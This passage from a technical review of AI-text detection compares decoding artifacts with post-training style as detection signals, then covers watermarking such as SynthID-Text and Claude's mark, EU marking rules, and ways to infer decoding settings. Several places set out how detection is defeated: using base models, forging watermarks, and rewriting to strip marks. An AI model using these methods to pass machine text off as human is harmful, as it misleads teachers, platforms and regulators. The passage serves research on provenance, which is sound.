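All of the paper's runs used a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, so the base model's text had been truncated too. Its average score for anything other than human authorship was 3.3% on GPTZero and 1.2% on Pangram. Truncation can therefore have added at most 3.3 and 1.2 percentage points to the base model's scores, while the change from base to instruction-tuned model added 66 and 82.

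The gap also appeared after AI-written openings, which have no human original to recite. This weakens the objection that the base model was simply reciting. Llama-3 may have seen some of these articles in training, and a detector would be right to call a recited article human. Another result in the paper also weakens the objection, since further training on ordinary web text restored much of the instruction-tuned models' human appearance.

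The choice of decoding rule is a more serious limitation. Xu and colleagues used nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, the rule that brought GPT-2's text closest to human writing, so they tested the decoding view in a setting where decoding should leave one of the faintest traces. They did not try a low temperature, a small k or greedy decoding. A commercial detector would probably recognize looping text from greedy decoding as machine-generated.

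### What commercial detectors learn from

Pangram's training data may explain much of the result. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), the company starts with texts it knows people wrote and gives each one to a language model, which writes a new text on the same topic. The model also edits parts of some originals so that the detector can learn to recognise mixed authorship. Pangram claims that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

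A detector could have such a low miss rate and still miss nearly everything a base model writes, because writing a new text on a given topic when instructed is a job for an assistant. A held-out sample of the training data that Pangram has described includes text from two assistants, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In the company's own explanation of its method, *How does Pangram work?*, Aerts (2026) also refers to assistants, writing that these models have to produce clear, helpful answers and that training instils preferences that are very hard to keep from showing. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, report that Pangram considers text from base models outside its detector's scope. They cite an August 2026 post by Pangram's Bradley Emi for the explanation that post-training leaves a detectable statistical signature. A base model, by contrast,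 learns to match human text as closely as it can.

GPTZero's result is harder to attribute to training data alone. The research group Epoch AI notes that Pangram does not use perplexity, whereas GPTZero says its method relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text. Such a detector should be sensitive to decoding, but GPTZero still classified the base model's text as human, perhaps because light truncation left the perplexity close to the human level.

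### A research detector with a smaller gap

Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, found the same pattern in milder form. Their detector uses two "soft prompts", sequences of 64 learned vectors that go in front of a text in place of written instructions. Training adjusts one of them, c_AI, until it makes AI text more predictable to a language model than human text, and adjusts the other, c_human, to do the reverse. The language model itself, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, stays unchanged. The score of a text x is the difference between its two log-likelihoods:

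score(x) = ln P(x | c_AI) − ln P(x | c_human)

A high score means the AI prompt explains the text better. The training texts came only from instruction-tuned models, from nine families including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers then tested the detector on RAID, which contains text from both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model family | Instruction-tuned | Base |
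|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.884 | 0.769 |
| Mistral | 0.980 | 0.767 |
| MPT | 0.970 | 0.790 |
| Mean | 0.944 | 0.776 |

The drop matters more in practice than it looks from the averages. If the human and machine scores formed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.944 would catch about 47% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.776 would catch about 10%.

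Still, 0.776 is far better than guessing, so the base models' text must differ from human writing in some way the detector can pick up. The difference could be a decoding artifact or a trace of the models' errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The detector was trained only on instruction-tuned output, and instructions may have less influence on what a base model writes. If the first reason is correct, adding base-model text to the training data should narrow the gap.

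RAID also varies the decoding strategy and repetition penalty. The comparison pools these settings, so it can't show whether the gap is wider under some settings than others.

### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training can make a model's text recognisable by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. One measure of this is the branching factor, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes as the effective number of plausible next steps. It is the exponential of the average entropy over the n steps of a text:

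B = exp((1/n) Σₜ Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t. The formula resembles perplexity, but it averages over every possible next token at each step, whereas perplexity uses only the tokens that occur in the text.

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that post-training typically divides a model's branching factor, the effective number of equally likely continuations, by 2 to 5. The reduction can be much larger at the start of a response, where in some cases the factor fell from 12 to 1.2.

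In the weather example, the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 have a branching factor of about 3.6. If post-training changed them to 0.97, 0.02, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the factor would fall to 1.2. The table gives the probability of *sunny* under several decoding rules before and after this change.

| Rule | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.97 |
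| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.9995 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |

Before post-training, the probability of *sunny* ranges from 0.50 to 1 depending on the decoding rule. Afterwards it is at least 0.97 under every rule. Truncation with k = 2 removes 25% of the probability before post-training and 1% after it. Yang and Holtzman also attribute assistants' insensitivity to decoding settings to this concentration of probability.

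The concentrated model would also be easier to recognise, even under pure sampling. If people choose among the five words with the original probabilities, their ten choices would all be *sunny* about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for the assistant. The assistant would therefore produce such a run roughly 750 times as often. For the base model under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, because its ten choices always stay inside the nucleus and people's do so 35% of the time. The example is extreme, because few assistants concentrate probability this heavily at ten steps in a row, and it assumes that the examiner knows both sets of probabilities. But it shows how training alone could leave a stronger trace than truncation does.

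Post-training also makes the exclusion rate harder to interpret as evidence for the decoding view. In the example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 excludes 10% of people's choices when applied to the base model and 50% when applied to the assistant. The rate is higher for the assistant because post-training had already made *cold* and *wet* improbable, and pure sampling from the assistant would rarely have produced them either. A shortage of words that people use can therefore come from training as well as from truncation.

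### Style

Post-training also changes which constructions a model tends to use. A decoding rule works only on probabilities, not grammar, so it can exaggerate an existing tendency but is unlikely to create one. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared the grammar and rhetoric of human and machine text. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the models used present participial clauses ("Smiling, she left") at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o used the agentless passive ("the window was broken") half as often as people did. The differences from human writing were largest for instruction-tuned models.

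It is less clear how far all assistants share one style. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that different models' texts are similar in meaning but differ in form, a difference that a common measure of similarity hides. If the forms differed completely, a detector trained on one company's assistant would be of little use on another's. Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this by training their detector on 500 pairs of human and AI texts, with all the AI texts from a single model family. On text from a range of other models, it still beat every other detector they compared. Training on some families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, worked less well than training on others.

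### Comparing the two explanations

The decoding view can't explain Xu and colleagues' main result. Both versions of Llama-3-8B used the same decoding rule at the same setting, but GPTZero and Pangram treated their texts very differently. If the detectors relied mainly on what nucleus sampling leaves out, they should have flagged the base model's text too.

But the post-training view can't explain the early detectors. GPT-2 is a base model, so its text had no assistant style, yet classifiers still recognised it. Ippolito and colleagues made a classifier do worse than guessing by changing only the decoding rule. The two-measurement classifier learned from GPT2-XL, so it can't have relied on assistant style either, and it still worked on newer models.

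These results are compatible because the detectors trained on different kinds of text. A classifier learns whatever best separates the two sets of texts it trains on. The GPT-2 detectors trained on base-model output generated under known decoding rules, so the effects of decoding were among the clearest differences between the sets. Commercial detectors train largely on assistant text, in which style is an easier and probably stronger signal.

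Training detectors to avoid false accusations may make them rely even more on style. Epoch AI notes that Pangram credits its low false-positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and training on them. Formulaic human writing is predictable, as decoded text often is, so a detector trained not to flag it may give predictability little weight.

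Predictability is a weak clue on its own. Jiang and colleagues tried ranking texts by their average log-likelihood under Qwen3-8B. On RAID's instruction-tuned text, this gave an AUROC of 0.78 and caught only 8% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, while their own detector reached 0.96 and caught 84%. So post-training probably leaves detectable traces beyond general predictability.

The base model's continuations may still have contained decoding artifacts. At the same nucleus setting, a passage with no excluded tokens can be strong evidence of machine authorship, so an examiner with Llama-3-8B and the opening sentences might have recognised many texts that both commercial detectors classified as human. Xu and colleagues tested what two products respond to, so their conclusion applies to detectors of that kind and doesn't establish how much evidence the text contains.

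Pangram's newer version does flag some base-model text. In a small check in September 2026, Dhingra and Pruthi found that switching off nucleus sampling did not lower its detection rate on one base model. If Pangram were flagging that text because nucleus sampling had removed the tail of unlikely tokens, restoring the tail should have lowered the rate. However, pure sampling also lets in more of the model's mistakes, which could have offset any reduction.

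Current evidence favors the post-training view for the assistants that most people use, at least as an explanation of what commercial detectors respond to. It favors the decoding view for base models, especially under strict truncation or low temperatures.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the model and the decoding rule independently. They would take base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, give them the same openings, and generate text of equal length under pure sampling and under progressively stricter rules. Let D(model, rule) be the share of the resulting texts that a detector flags. The effect of each cause on its own is then

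decoding effect = D(base, strict) − D(base, pure)

post-training effect = D(instruct, pure) − D(base, pure)

The two views make different predictions for two of the four combinations.

| Combination | If decoding is the main cause | If post-training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base, pure sampling | Rarely flagged | Rarely flagged |
| Base, strict rule | Often flagged | Rarely flagged |
| Instruct, pure sampling | Rarely flagged | Often flagged |
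| Instruct, strict rule | Often flagged | Often flagged |

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model under light truncation only, so the two combinations that matter most are still missing. If post-training concentrates probability as much as Yang and Holtzman found, the rule should also matter less for the instruction-tuned models:

D(instruct, strict) − D(instruct, pure) < D(base, strict) − D(base, pure)

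This comparison would need care, because if a detector already flags nearly all of an assistant's text, a stricter rule can hardly raise the rate.

The answer would also depend on the detector. Testing a commercial product would show what detector users currently rely on. To find out which traces the text contains, the researchers would need a second classifier trained on equal amounts of text from every combination.

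To separate concentration from style, the researchers could add a condition in which they lower the base model's temperature until its branching factor matches the assistant's. If detectors then flagged both equally often, narrow word choice, whether caused by training or decoding, would be enough to explain detection. If they still flagged the assistant far more often, they would have to be responding to its style. Readers would also need to rate the texts, because detectors could react to the repetition that a low temperature may cause or the nonsense that pure sampling may produce.

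Outsiders can run this test only on downloadable models, and even some of those sold as base models may not be suitable. Dhingra and Pruthi note that developers now mix synthetic text and reasoning traces into pretraining data, so a nominal base model may already share some traits with an assistant. Older models avoid most of this problem, and RAID already contains text from base and instruction-tuned versions of three of them, generated with more than one decoding strategy. Jiang and colleagues have scored those texts, so a first approximation might need little more than breaking down their averages by decoding strategy.

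## The view that provenance needs deliberate marks

The traces described so far exist because the decoding rule or the training makes machine text differ from human writing. Nobody designed those differences, and developers have good reasons to reduce them. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) give this as one argument for Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text. Unlike a watermark, a classifier depends on the model writing differently from people. That difference may shrink as models improve, so someone has to keep retraining the classifier, which may also wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers.

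### A ceiling on detection

The argument has a mathematical form. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources of text are. It is the largest gap, over every possible set of texts E, between the probabilities that the two sources produce a text in that set:

TV = max over E of |P(human text is in E) − P(machine text is in E)|

Identical sources have a TV of 0, and sources that never produce the same text have a TV of 1. A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that limit over all false-positive rates gives the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved for every possible detector:

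AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2 the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last row matters most for accusations of plagiarism. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the two sources hardly overlap.

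The theorem rules out good detection only where TV is small, and Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models will make it small. To test this, they trained small networks on three-token sequences from an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew, and larger networks came closer to those probabilities. They also sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the results with human web text. The estimated distance fell from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. However, merging thousands of tokens into five groups can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances may be much larger.

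Neither test involved an assistant, and post-training tends to move a model's text away from human writing. Truncation also keeps TV high. By the earlier estimate, about 0.8% of 100-token human passages stay inside the nucleus, while all unedited machine passages do, so TV is at least 0.99 for a known prompt. Even if half of human writing were formulaic, as in the earlier example, 18% of human passages would stay inside and TV would still be at least 0.82. Truncation would exclude some words that humans use even if the model were perfect, so better prediction alone would not lower TV enough for the bound to matter.

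The bound threatens detection when the model is good and the decoding rule puts few limits on sampling. Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that an adversary could deliberately shrink the distance between machine and human text by training a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, their evidence adds up, and the distance between n human posts and n machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast:

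TV(n posts) = 1 − exp(−n·C + o(n))

C is the Chernoff information, which measures how much each post helps to tell the sources apart. It is positive whenever the sources differ at all, and the o(n) term becomes negligible relative to n as n grows.

Suppose people use some turn of phrase in 50% of their posts, a machine uses it in 60%, and they differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a single post is nearly worthless as evidence. Over 100 posts, people average 50 uses and the machine 60, with a typical random variation of about 5 either way. The AUROC is then about 0.92, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of people catches only about 37% of machines. Over 400 posts, it catches about 95%. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the random variation grows only with its square root. This is why Chakraborty and colleagues find that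 the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the amount of text needed.

A missing tail accumulates faster than this. A single excluded word settles the matter, so the text needed grows only as 1/TV.

In their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, adding a second, independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra text probably helped the classifier.

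The reply is weakest in assuming that samples are independent. Posts from one account share a subject and often a prompt, so the hundredth may add little evidence to the first ten. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but the amount of text needed then rises with the size of each related group and the strength of the dependence. The reasoning also requires every sample to come from the same source, but many people write some of their posts and generate others. A teacher with one essay can't collect 400 more. The essay's sentences provide some repeated samples, but they aren't independent because they share an author and a topic.

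### How SynthID-Text marks a text

A watermark creates the distance that the bound requires, but only for someone who holds the key. SynthID-Text does this by changing how the software makes its random choices.

Before generating each token, the software computes a seed from the last four tokens and a secret key. The same four tokens and key always give the same seed. The software uses the seed to assign each token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, which looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. It then draws two candidates from the next-token distribution and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

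That is one round. The full method is a knockout tournament with m rounds and a fresh set of scores for each. Three rounds start with eight candidates, some of which may be the same token, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would start with more than a billion candidates, so it is easier to calculate the winner's probabilities directly. For one round these are

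p′ᵢ = pᵢ · (1 + gᵢ − q), where q = Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ

Here gᵢ is the score of token i, and q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) uses the example "The weather today is cold and", with four possible next words. The table shows one round applied to his probabilities for those words, under two opposite sets of scores.

| Word | Original | If *overcast* and *gloomy* score 1 | If *grey* and *cloudy* score 1 | Average |
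|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.465 | 0.135 | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.068 | 0.15 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.05 |

Each set of scores is as likely as its opposite, so the changes cancel out and *grey* still comes up half the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion. The software extends it from single tokens to a whole response by skipping the watermark whenever the same four preceding tokens have already occurred. However, separate responses to the same prompt become somewhat more alike.

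To check a text, the key holder recomputes the scores and averages them over all T tokens and m rounds:

Score(x) = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

In this formula, rₜ is the seed at step t and gₗ is the scoring function for round l. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average higher.

An examiner can run this check without the model, the prompt or the decoding rule, all of which they would need to measure a missing tail. The false-positive rate is also much easier to predict. Formulaic writers are no more likely than anyone else to choose words that score high under a secret key, provided the check counts each repeated phrase only once. The check therefore doesn't disadvantage them as probability-based detectors do.

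That protection lasts only while the pattern stays secret. Sadasivan and colleagues attacked an earlier watermark that favours a "green list" of tokens chosen according to the preceding token. They queried the model a million times, estimated the lists for 181 common words, and built a tool that helps people write text the detector misclassifies as watermarked. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013. SynthID-Text uses four preceding tokens, so an attacker has far more combinations to learn, but Dathathri and colleagues still list such forgery among its vulnerabilities.

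Watermarking appears to have a negligible effect on quality. Google DeepMind compared about 20 million watermarked and ordinary responses from its Gemini chatbot. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either. The 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time per token on a smaller model.

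### Marks and artifacts at the same step

SynthID-Text acts at the step where decoding artifacts arise, when a token is chosen from the next-token distribution. The software first applies temperature, top-k and top-p, and the tournament then draws its candidates from the remaining tokens. Watermarked text therefore still lacks the tokens that truncation excluded, so a text can contain both a watermark and decoding artifacts.

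The two also compete. The tournament can favour high-scoring tokens only when there is a real choice, so a rule that narrows the choice weakens the mark. Averaged over all possible scores, the winner of the first round has an expected score of

E[g] = 1/2 + (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)/4

If one token has all the probability, the sum of squares is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, the same as for unmarked text. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, "Tomorrow will be".

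| Distribution | Expected first-round score |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.665 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.647 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.611 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.606 |
| Greedy | 0.500 |
| Pure sampling after post-training | 0.515 |

In this example, the decoding rules that depart most from the model's own probabilities leave the least room for a deliberate mark, and post-training leaves less room than any of them except greedy decoding. A one-round watermark would need about 50 tokens to catch half of all marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate if every token had the first distribution, and about 6,300 if every token had the distribution after post-training. Real assistants are rarely that certain at every step. Further rounds add evidence, but each also uses up some of the available choice. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and those trained on human feedback tend to leave less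 choice. The concentration that helps ordinary detectors recognise an assistant's text therefore also makes that text harder to watermark.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark the text of its Claude models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) traces the news to a help page from 10 August, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gave a fuller explanation on 14 August. The method, a version of SynthID-Text, changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares it to a board game where players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can later recognise the sequence. The mark contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

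Most of the limits Anthropic describes arise because the watermark can only work where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only *Mathematica* is correct, so the watermark has nothing to act on. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because much of the code has to be exact, and short passages contain too few choices for a reliable result. When Claude proofreads an essay, only its corrections can carry the mark. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

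A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key or method. Anthropic contrasts this approach with detectors such as Pangram, which have no key and look for telltale phrasing.

Anthropic's current help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models that support text watermarks, including several from before August. For six of the older ones (Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 3, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, and Haiku 4.5), it warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. The warning does not cover Opus 4.7, the model with which Anthropic reportedly removed those settings. A low temperature would weaken any mark of this kind, but a higher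 one should strengthen it, and SynthID-Text can work at any temperature above zero. Since the warning applies to both higher and lower values, the problem may come from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic offers its watermark detector only in a private preview, to regulators, journalists, researchers and other eligible organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Even a provider's representatives may be unsure which output is marked. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent corrected an earlier answer after consulting the team and confirmed that the text is watermarked.

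### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which in effect reflects the view that provenance needs deliberate marks. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

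These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force shortly before that date. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and later ones had to comply immediately. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the delay did not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes.

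The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The legal duty to mark applies either way, and signing does not by itself prove compliance.

Signatories must generally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens. According to the Code, the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. To compensate, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts.

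The final Code makes fingerprinting and logging optional. Both involve keeping a record of what a system has produced and comparing later texts with it, so "fingerprinting" here does not refer to decoding artifacts. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft had required these records "where necessary". Forensic detection, which generally means looking for traces in content without relying on a mark, is also optional, so European rules require deliberate marks but not the use of accidental traces.

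### Text without a mark

Defenders of accidental traces can reply that marks work only where someone adds them. Sadasivan and colleagues themselves warn that watermarking has to cover all the major models, because an adversary can otherwise use one without it. Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to cover. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced the watermark as an option in a widely used software library. Whoever runs a model supplies the keys and switches the watermark on, so they can also leave it off. Dathathri and colleagues accept that text from such sources needs other methods, including detectors that look for unintended traces.

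Suppose that 400 of the 500 machine essays in the earlier example come from watermarked models and that the watermark detector catches them all. The other 100 remain among 10,000 human essays, so the odds that an unmarked essay is human rise from 20:1 to 100:1. The earlier estimate for a 100-token passage was a ratio of 120:1 from a missing tail, which would bring those odds only to about even. A longer passage could provide much stronger evidence, but only under the same demanding assumptions about what the examiner knows.

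Accidental traces are easiest to examine in downloadable models, which are also the hardest to watermark. Anyone can run these models and calculate which tokens a given rule would have allowed, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model that reveals no probabilities. However, the person running a downloadable model can also choose settings that leave fainter traces.

Heavy editing also weakens deliberate marks. A token's score in SynthID-Text depends on that token and the four before it, so one changed word can disrupt five scores. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores remain intact. If they replace 20%, 33% do. Hugging Face recommends the same five-token window as a default because a longer one makes the mark easier to detect but more fragile. Thorough rewriting or translation by another model can remove most of the signal.

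The missing tail is at least as fragile, since three tail tokens in 100 were enough to favour a human author in the earlier calculation. Any evidence left in heavily edited text is therefore more likely to come from the style that post-training produced, to the extent that this style survives the editing.

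## How much a text reveals about its decoding settings

The earlier calculations about missing words assumed that the examiner knew the decoding rule, but usually the examiner has to infer it. A finished text gives some indication, repeated queries to the system give a better one, and the most precise estimates require the model's probabilities.

### Finished texts alone

In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier could identify the decoding settings used to generate an article it had not seen before. They generated tens of thousands of articles under each setting with Grover, a news-writing model, and gave the classifiers up to 500 tokens of each article. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest classifier, which ignores word order, and of a small transformer that uses it.

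| What varied | Values | Guessing | Ignoring word order | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus p | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 33% | 55% | 54% |
| Nucleus p | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 33% | 69% | 70% |
| Nucleus p | five values, 0.75 to 0.95 | 20% | 56% | 60% |
| Top-k | 10, 30, 50 | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| Top-k | five values, 10 to 50 | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| Length of human opening | 10, 50, 100 tokens | 33% | 42% | 44% |
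| Model size | three sizes | 33% | 44% | 42% |

The decoding rule was easier to identify from the text than the size of the model. Classifiers told three well-spaced values of p apart about 70% of the time, but managed at most 44% for the three sizes of Grover. Closer settings were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was slightly higher for five values of p than for the three highest, although more options should make the task harder. The stricter settings may differ more from one another, but Tay and colleagues don't discuss this.

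Word order added very little. The simplest classifier ignores it, yet came within four points of the transformer on the five values of p. This fits how truncation works, since a stricter setting removes rare words wherever they would have appeared.

When the researchers added human articles as another option, the classifiers identified these more than 90% of the time. Recognising machine text was therefore much easier than identifying the decoding setting that produced it.

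Tay and colleagues conclude that tracing text to its source is easier than expected. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because each classifier selected from a short list of settings for one known model, Grover, and was trained on thousands of news articles from each setting. They did not test the classifiers on another model's text. A model with sharper probabilities might produce the same words at p = 0.95 as Grover does at p = 0.85, and the classifier would then predict the wrong setting.

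### Repeated queries

Someone who can query the system can estimate its decoding settings without training data. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues estimated k and p by asking the same question many times and counting the different answers.

To estimate k in top-k sampling, the researchers used prompts with far more than k plausible answers. In one, they asked for a list of random nouns and supplied 16 examples, so thousands of nouns could come next. They kept only the first word of each response. With k = 40, they could never see more than 40 different words, and with enough queries they would see all 40.

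The number of queries needed follows from a classic puzzle about collecting a full set of coupons. If k answers are equally likely, the chance that a particular one is still missing after n queries is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ ≤ exp(−n/k)

If all k answers are equally likely, the chance that a given answer hasn't appeared after n = 2k ln k queries is at most 1/k², so the chance that any answer is missing is at most 1/k. For k = 40, about 295 queries reveal the whole set at least 97.5% of the time. Real answers are never equally likely, so the method needs more queries. Ippolito and colleagues used two prompts, one for nouns and one for adverbs. They stopped when both prompts gave the same number of distinct words and every observed word had appeared at least twice, or after 3,200 queries per prompt.

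The paper tests this method on four open models, with k set at random between 1 and 500. The estimate of k was exactly right in 0% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, and within five of the true value in 71% to 81%. The paper gives the average error as 0.9 to 2.3, but that can't be the average size of the error when at least 19% of the estimates were off by more than five. Perhaps overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Most of the errors came from values of k above 300, which few applications use.

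Estimating p takes more than a count, because the number of allowed words changes with the context. The researchers needed a prompt for which they already knew the probabilities of the answers, such as "She came to visit in the month of". If they saw c different answers, the true p had to lie between two sums of the ranked probabilities:

p₁ + … + p₍c₋₁₎ < p ≤ p₁ + … + p₍c₎

In the weather example, a system that only answers *sunny*, *cold* or *wet* must have a p above 0.75 and no higher than 0.90. Ippolito and colleagues took the upper limit and averaged it over two prompts, the second of which asked for a date in March.

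The same three answers would fit top-k sampling with k = 3. To tell the two rules apart, the researchers used a second prompt with a very different spread of answers. If, for example, its five possible answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, top-k sampling with k = 3 would still give three answers, but nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would give four. In tests on systems that used nucleus sampling, the counts from the two prompts usually differed enough to rule out top-k. The method fails only near the extremes, where both rules become greedy decoding or pure sampling.

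The weak point is the list of known probabilities, which the researchers have to take from another model when the system is closed. The table shows how often their estimate of p fell within 0.05 of the true value when the list came from GPT-2 or GPT-3.

| Model tested | Probabilities from GPT-2 Base | Probabilities from GPT-3 Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
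| Pythia 2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |

The true values of p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 would have been right about 10% of the time. With the wrong reference model, the method could be less accurate than always guessing 0.5.

Ippolito and colleagues also tried their method for estimating p on ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. In 115 simulated rolls of a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. A fair die would miss any given number in 115 rolls only about 0.3% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain six missing numbers. Four prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. The researchers took their reference probabilities from whichever of five GPT-3 versions gave answers most like ChatGPT's. They couldn't check these estimates because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's settings.

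### Queries combined with probabilities

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) covered more decoding rules, including temperature, beam search and combinations of rules. Most of this work also required the model's probabilities for at least its two most likely tokens, which OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 then provided.

One method identifies the decoding rule by elimination. If the same prompt always gives the same text, the rule is greedy decoding or beam search. To tell these apart, the tester requests longer and longer continuations. Greedy decoding only adds words, whereas beam search sometimes revises earlier ones. In one example, requesting one more token changed "Students opened their doors to the public" to "Students opened their doors for the first time".

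If the output varies, the next step is to look for a temperature. Write pᵢ for the model's probability of a token and p′ᵢ for the share of responses in which it appears. Then for any two tokens i and j,

T = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) / ln(p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ)

In the weather example, the model gives *sunny* twice the probability of *cold*. If *sunny* appears four times as often in the output, T is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. Truncation doesn't affect this result because it rescales both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out. Once the temperature is known, a similar comparison gives p. Nucleus sampling divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so pᵢ/p′ᵢ is approximately p. If *sunny* has a probability of 0.50 in the model and 0.56 in the output, p is about 0.9.

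With 10,000 queries to GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues estimated a true temperature of 0.85 as 0.86, and their estimates of p were typically within 0.01. Finding k took from 700 queries for k = 30 to 8,000 for k = 100, or up to 20,000 when the system also lowered the temperature. They also built 100 systems with random rules and settings and correctly identified the combination of rules in all of them. The worst case, top-k followed by nucleus sampling, took about 400,000 short queries, which at the prices of the time would have cost $0.80 on the cheapest version of GPT-3 and $40 on the most expensive.

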